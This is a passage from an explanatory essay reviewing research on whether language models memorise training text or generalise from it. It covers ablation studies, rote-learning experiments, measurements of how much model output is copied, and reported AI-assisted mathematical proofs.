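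A different test, predicting the last word of a story passage, identified a different set of heads, and removing that set also reduced recall substantially. Recall therefore doesn't seem to depend on one small group of heads in these models. Some memory also remained after the removal. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, the top choice in a memorised passage was typically about 6,600 times as likely as the runner-up before the removal and about 37 times as likely afterwards, compared with six times in other text.

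This supports Merullo and colleagues' finding that a model can lose most of its exact recall and still predict well. The support is limited because Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured prediction on the same kind of text they had used to choose the heads and didn't test reasoning.

### A dependence that runs one way

Exact recall can rely on general mechanisms that work well without it. Experiments on small models trained on deliberately wrong answers show that this can happen. Two findings that seem to conflict may therefore both be right. Huang and colleagues conclude that exact recall is intertwined with general ability, while Merullo and colleagues largely remove exact recall and find that logical reasoning survives.

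In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained such models on two tasks after replacing 5% of the training answers with wrong ones. One task was adding four-digit numbers. The other was answering questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which a model can answer by first finding Adam's mentor and then that person's crush. Since the wrong answers follow no rule, a model can learn them only by memorising.

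The models learned the rules first. Early in training, the addition model gave the correct answer even to sums it had seen only with a wrong answer. If the training data gave 7143 as the answer to 3012 + 2473, the model still answered 5485. Later in training, it switched to the memorised answers.

The trained model seems to compute the correct answer to the wrongly labelled sums and then replace it with the memorised one. When the researchers read the model's internal state one layer before the end, it indicated the correct first digit for about half of these sums and the memorised digit for about a tenth. After the last layer, it indicated the memorised digit almost every time.

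In the other task, the researchers removed information about who the mentor was while the model was answering a question whose wrong answer it had memorised. This made the memorised answer less likely, even though looking it up directly from the question wouldn't require knowing the mentor. The same removal harmed correct answers to new questions more. Memorised answers therefore relied on the reasoning steps, but less heavily than correct answers to new questions did.

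Reasoning depended much less on recall. Du and colleagues took the finished addition model and reset its neurons' activity, layer by layer, to the values in a version saved before it memorised the errors. Most of the memorised errors disappeared, and the model still added new numbers correctly. For the sum 3536 + 4028, which it had memorised as 6108, training had mainly reduced the activity of a few neurons. The most influential one fell from 2.07 to 0.18 for that sum, but its response to most other sums hardly changed.

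These networks had only four or eight layers and memorised single wrong answers, not pages of text, so they are only loosely comparable to a model that reproduces novels. But if recall in larger models also depends on ordinary prediction, that would account for most of the evidence from them. It would explain why a control model can do part of the recall, and why removing what is specific to memorised text leaves most of ordinary prediction intact.

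The two studies also differ in how much they tried to remove. Huang and colleagues tested methods that try to delete one passage without changing anything else, which is difficult when few weights are used only for that passage. Merullo and colleagues removed a large share of the rarely used structure in three layers at once and accepted whatever else was lost.

Researchers still disagree about how much suppressing exact recall harms a model's other abilities. Huang and colleagues expect that isolating and suppressing it without making the model worse will be very difficult and will probably take new techniques. The rise in perplexity and the loss of arithmetic after the curvature edit support this view, but the scores for logic and for questions about a supplied text do not.

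The critic's claim that models do everything "in the same way" is therefore probably wrong about logic and about answering from a supplied text, at least in OLMo 2 7B. It is closer to the truth for rare facts. It may or may not hold for arithmetic, because the model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Comparing the edit's effect on common and rare sums might help to show which. If the model recalls sums as it recalls facts, the edit should damage the rare ones most, whereas damage to a general method of calculating should affect both.

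## What models do beyond repeating text

A language model might be able to recite a text but not answer questions about it, like a student who has memorised a history textbook without understanding it. Experiments that remove recall but leave reasoning intact don't settle whether a model can use what it has memorised, because the reasoning they test may never have relied on the memorised passages. A more direct test is to have a model memorise something new and then check whether it can use the content.

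### Learning a fact and learning its wording

Real facts are hard to use for this because they appear online in many versions. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) uses invented events instead. The researchers had GPT-4o write 100 premises about made-up people and places and expand each into an outline listing the details. GPT-4o then turned the outlines into documents in five styles, such as news articles and encyclopedia entries, and wrote questions about them. The researchers used only questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without seeing the document.

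Researchers trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. At first, the models got better at predicting related documents that the researchers had held out of training. After enough repetition, they could complete the last 50 tokens of many training documents exactly. As they continued to memorise, their predictions of the held-out documents got worse, so the best conditions for exact recall were not the best for learning that carries over to other texts.

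Models trained only on the outlines, which state the facts about each event in their plainest form, soon memorised them almost perfectly. But this improved their answers to multiple-choice questions less than training on the documents did, which fits the Hubble results on paraphrased biographies. However, there were far fewer outlines than documents, so each outline was also repeated more often in training. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of repetition from that of varied wording.

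To find out whether the better answers came from learning facts, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about two thirds of the events, then tested it on all the events.

| Questions about | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events the model never trained on | 30.5% | 43.4% |

Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points for the familiar events and 12.9 for the unfamiliar ones, so only about half a point of the gain clearly depended on having trained on the specific event. The rest probably came from features that all the invented events shared, such as the kinds of names and answers GPT-4o tends to make up.

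Flaws in the questions also contributed. Some offered two nearly identical answers, such as "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity". Almost a third of the questions included the odd phrase "Western and Eastern" as a choice. The model had initially picked that phrase in about a quarter of the questions on familiar events that it learned to answer, and it could learn to reject the phrase without knowing anything about the event. Without the comparison with unfamiliar events, the rise from 31.9% to 45.3% would have looked like good evidence that the model had learned the facts.

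### Who did what in a memorised sentence

In *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that have memorised a sentence can identify the people in it by their roles. They used 500 invented facts, most with at least three roles. In one, a film director called Paxton presents a film idea to a producer, Helen, and an actor, Blake. They collected ten wordings of each fact and fine-tuned ten models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on the 5,000 sentences. They gave the models each sentence up to its first verb and trained them to supply the rest.

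After training, the models completed these sentences exactly 76% to 87% of the time. The researchers then asked them to complete new sentences, such as one that describes the director who presented the idea to Helen and Blake and leaves a blank for the director's name. The models completed these exactly only 10% to 24% of the time. Adding 30% of the new sentences to the training data, to teach the models the format, raised accuracy on the rest to between 16% and 31%.

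Ma and colleagues show that a language model can recall a sentence and still fail to answer a simple question about it. They also draw the broader conclusion that language models can't link roles with the people who fill them. This doesn't follow, because they didn't test whether the models could answer the same questions when the sentence was included in the prompt.

The way the sentences were split may also have made the task harder. Paxton's name comes before the verb in that wording, so the model received it as input and wasn't trained to produce it. Ma and colleagues reply that the ten wordings had no fixed order, so order alone can't explain the failures.

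They also looked for the missing links inside the models by training a simple classifier to decide whether a role and a name belong together, based on the model's internal numbers for the two words. It did badly, but it would have done badly whatever the model had learned, because it calculates one score for the role and another for the name, then adds them. The two correct pairs, director–Paxton and producer–Helen, therefore have the same combined total as the two wrong ones, director–Helen and producer–Paxton, so no choice of scores can put both correct pairs above a threshold and both wrong pairs below it. The researchers report that more flexible classifiers supported their conclusion, which is better evidence, though failing to find the information this way can't prove that it is absent.

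### From rote learning to usable facts

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found that a model can learn to use facts it first memorised in a meaningless form. They invented 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as a person and their mother or a book and its author. They joined the names with an arbitrary symbol, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", and trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on each pair 20 times. The training gave no indication that [X] meant "mother".

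In a second stage, they fine-tuned the model on ordinary questions, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", for half the pairs, using only one wording and going through the questions once. Before this stage, the model's answers to ordinary questions contained the right name 36% of the time. Afterwards, they did so 76% of the time for pairs left out of this stage. The model could also answer questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although the fine-tuning had used only English.

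More rote learning made the second stage more effective. The model answered 35% of newly worded questions about books and their authors correctly if it had gone through the pairs three times, and 98% if it had gone through them 20 times. A model can therefore learn to do more than recite what it has memorised by rote.

The model may have learned something quite narrow in the second stage, though. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model that had memorised 100 mother-and-child pairs on claims that the mothers in 50 of the pairs were abusing their children. The model extended the accusation to the other 50 and still answered the original questions correctly. This suggests it had learned to connect a new question with a stored list of pairs, which doesn't require understanding what a mother is.

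The model did much worse when it had to do more than look up a pair. When the researchers trained it to answer some questions in reverse, from mother to child, it got 26% of the remaining reversed questions right, compared with 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The results were less certain for questions that combined two facts, such as where a person's mother studied. Accuracy was 14% without rote learning and after 5, 10 and 15 rounds, then rose to 36% after 20. On a multiple-choice version, 20 rounds raised accuracy only from 8% to 16%.

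When the researchers put the relevant facts in the prompt, the model answered 100% of the reversed questions and 95% of the combined ones correctly. It could therefore reason about these facts when it read them, but often not when it had to recall them. The same Qwen model was one of the ten that Ma and colleagues tested. It named the right person 14% of the time in their study, and the cause may well be the same. Attention heads can directly reach every name in a prompt, but a memorised sentence can help only if the wording of the question leads the model to recall it.

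### Rote learning and rule learning in the same recital

Even when a model reproduces a text perfectly, rote learning may explain only part of its accuracy. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* with two people who memorize a paragraph of German, one who speaks German and one who speaks only English. The German speaker can predict many of the words from the grammar and meaning, and so relies less on memory.

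Their measure applies this idea to models:

memorisation = (best loss without the text − loss with it) ÷ best loss without the text

The best loss without the text is the lowest loss on that text that a model reaches at any point while training only on other texts in the same language. If this is 2.0 and a model trained on the text has a loss of 0.5, the score is 0.75. If training on the text never brings the loss below 2.0, the researchers count none of it as memorised. This measure is stricter than the usual counterfactual one, which compares the two models at the same stage of training and so may count some general learning as memorisation.

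Ghosh and colleagues trained open models on artificial languages whose grammar they had designed. By the time the models were best at predicting new strings, they had memorised a sizeable share of the training strings in the more repetitive languages and nearly all of them in the more varied ones. The researchers conclude that models can't learn a language optimally without memorising some of the training strings. But when they temporarily left out strings that the models already predicted well, the models memorised less and learned the language at least as well. Much of the memorisation under ordinary training was therefore unnecessary for learning the language.

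The paper introduces its work with Herbert Simon's remark that teachers know the difference between learning a lesson by rote and learning it with understanding. Its measure captures a narrower difference, between memorising a string and learning the rules that produce such strings. The artificial languages had rules but no meaning, so a model could master them completely without any grasp of meaning.

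### Code that does the same thing in different words

A model can also retain what a text means, or what a program does, without retaining the wording. Computer code is well suited to studying this because researchers can run two programs and compare their behaviour instead of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* describes such a test on four open models and five programming languages. The researchers selected functions (short, named pieces of a program) that contained specific logic, such as a company's business rules. They gave a model the first line of a function and some of the code before it, and let it write the rest. An AI coding agent then wrote ten inputs, ran the original function and the model's version on each, and compared everything they did, including error messages and changes to files.

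similarity = inputs on which both versions behave identically ÷ all inputs tested

The researchers counted a function as functionally memorised if the similarity was at least 80% but the wording differed substantially. They also required that a version of the model saved before it trained on this code did not reproduce the function's behaviour.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met these conditions. One of these functions used fixed values for particular cities. OLMo 3 32B's code for it had a different structure but gave the same results on 80% of the inputs, while code from the earlier version of the model matched on none.

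Wording is a poor guide to what a model has taken from its training data, at least for code. A search for matching text would have missed 92% of the functions whose behaviour OLMo 3 32B reproduced. Of the functions it reproduced almost word for word, 67% didn't behave like the originals, sometimes because the matching text was mostly boilerplate.

The repeated-exposure account seems to apply to behaviour as well as text. Python functions whose behaviour the model reproduced without copying their text had an average of 83 differently worded near-equivalents in the training data, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. Training on many versions of the same logic may lead a model to store what they have in common.

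These results are easy to overstate. The researchers compared the model's code with only one original, so its apparently new wording could have come from one of the other 83 versions. The model had also trained on other code since the earlier version of the model was saved, and may have become better at writing code in general. Better general skill is an unlikely explanation for the function with the cities, because it wouldn't supply those particular values. But it could account for more ordinary functions, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their cases may be generalisation.

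### How much of a model's ordinary output is copied

Most of these tests use prompts designed to bring out what a model has memorised, but people usually ask for something else, such as a letter or an explanation. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports how much existing text appears in answers to such requests.

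The researchers gave GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models from 2024 a total of 3,696 prompts for 15 kinds of writing, including satire, film reviews, tutorials and encyclopedia articles. Since the companies don't publish their training data, they searched for matches in ten terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. Their main measure was the share of an answer's characters that fell within a matching passage of at least 50 characters. They discounted text that also appeared in the prompt, so that copying from the prompt wouldn't count as recall.

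This share averaged from about 7% for Gemini to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus, and it depended heavily on the task. Encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27%, while half the short stories written for an online forum's prompts contained no match. Overall, explanatory writing had three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing. That makes sense, because there are far fewer usual ways to explain how to change a tyre than to tell a story.

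Long matches were rare. About 2.5% of answers contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000 characters. The longest matches included a 1,170-character passage from a Wikipedia article about black holes, and many of the others were computer code.

Some short matches are unavoidable. Fifty characters is about nine words of English, the length of "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which one of the Llama models wrote. A phrase like this will nearly always turn up in a large collection of text. As a rough calculation, suppose each word in the phrase has a 1 in 20 chance of following the words before it. The chance that the phrase starts at any given point is then about one in 500 billion (20⁹). Ten terabytes of text is about 1.7 trillion words, so it should contain the phrase about three times even if nobody copied it. On the same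 assumption, the chance of even one accidental match for an 18-word passage would be less than one in 100 billion.

People use stock phrases too, so their writing provides a baseline. The researchers collected stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training data ended. In all three groups, more than half the texts had no match of 50 characters. The models' median overlap was higher for most kinds of writing, at up to 7.5%.

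Film reviews were a partial exception, because plagiarism raised the average share of matching text in human reviews to over 7%. Of the 135 human reviews that consisted almost entirely of matching text, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site and another 21 came from other websites.

The models' higher rates could mean that they were recalling particular documents, or just that they write more conventionally than people do. A comparison of news articles suggests that recall plays a part. Overlap was almost twice as high for articles about real events from before a model's training data ended as for articles about later ones. However, the search collection couldn't contain reports of the later events, or quotations from the people involved, so even a writer who had memorised no articles would probably show less overlap for those events.

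How much a model copies also depends on how developers train it after it has learned to predict text. In *ParaPO* (2025), Chen, Brahman and colleagues looked for eleven-token sequences in creative writing by Llama 3.1 8B that also appeared in a large text collection. The share was 17.3% for the original model and 8.7% for a version trained to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Training that version to favour paraphrases over memorised passages reduced the share to 5.5%.

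This training didn't necessarily erase the passages. The researchers trained another version to copy or avoid copying as the prompt instructed. With copying allowed, it could recall famous books and poems about as well as before. With copying discouraged, it reproduced passages from web pages 7.6% of the time, down from 19.9%. A low rate of copying can therefore reflect a tendency to reword, so it doesn't show how much a model has memorised.

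In the study by Aerni and colleagues, at least 85% of the average model's output had no match of 50 characters. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models mostly paste together long passages. It doesn't show that the unmatched text was original, because the search would have missed paraphrases, shorter fragments and anything published after March 2022.

### Results that no training text contained

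Failing to find an earlier source for a model's output doesn't prove that the output is original, because the search may have missed one. A model's solution to an open problem is better evidence of originality, because there was no earlier solution to copy.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof, which also covers a more general version of the conjecture, with the company's model Claude. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein reports that computer checks confirmed both results. In such a check, a program verifies that every step follows logically from the previous ones, so a proof that only sounds right would fail.

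Claude produced another such result in December, when it settled the invariant subspace problem. Hilbert spaces extend the geometry of lengths and angles to infinitely many dimensions. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved rule for moving the points of such a space, must map some smaller part of the space into itself, apart from trivial cases. Claude constructed an operator that does not. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("Five pages against a century of research"), reports that the proof passed a machine check.

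*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the proof, which three checking programs accepted. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces. This matters because mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class, and a model could have recited one of those.

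In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to tackle a physics problem from his former field. He chose a long calculation of how particles scatter in a simplified theory, which physicists knew how to do in principle but which seemed out of reach in practice. A month later, Claude had calculated the result to very high precision.

These results refute Reisner's claim that language models only copy, because copying alone can't explain a correct proof that nobody had written before. Ghosh and colleagues likewise say that models solve open mathematical problems by learning general patterns, not necessarily by memorising.

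The proofs almost certainly recombine definitions and methods from the training data, just as human proofs recombine known ones, but doing this successfully requires a way to choose among them. A checking program can reject invalid steps, but it can't identify which valid steps lead towards the theorem. If a proof took 1,000 steps and offered only two valid choices at each, there would be about 10³⁰¹ possible routes, too many for blind recombination to have a realistic chance of finding one that works.

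The results are less of a problem for Bender and Koller's argument about meaning, because a formal proof can be checked by its form alone. The checking program applies rules to symbols, and nobody's intentions affect the outcome. If understanding mathematics means using its concepts correctly in new situations, the proofs are strong evidence of it. Someone who thinks understanding requires something more, such as grasping a speaker's intentions, can accept the proofs without changing their mind.

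The proofs also do not show that a model understands any particular passage it recites, since it may recite the passage without using the abilities it needed for the proofs. Models' abilities can be uneven in other ways too. Leading models failed to copy long, repetitive strings that fitted easily into their prompts. However, each time a model correctly uses a memorised definition in a proof, that is evidence that it can work with the definition. For a page of *Harry Potter*, the equivalent evidence would be correct answers to questions about the page that no one had already answered.
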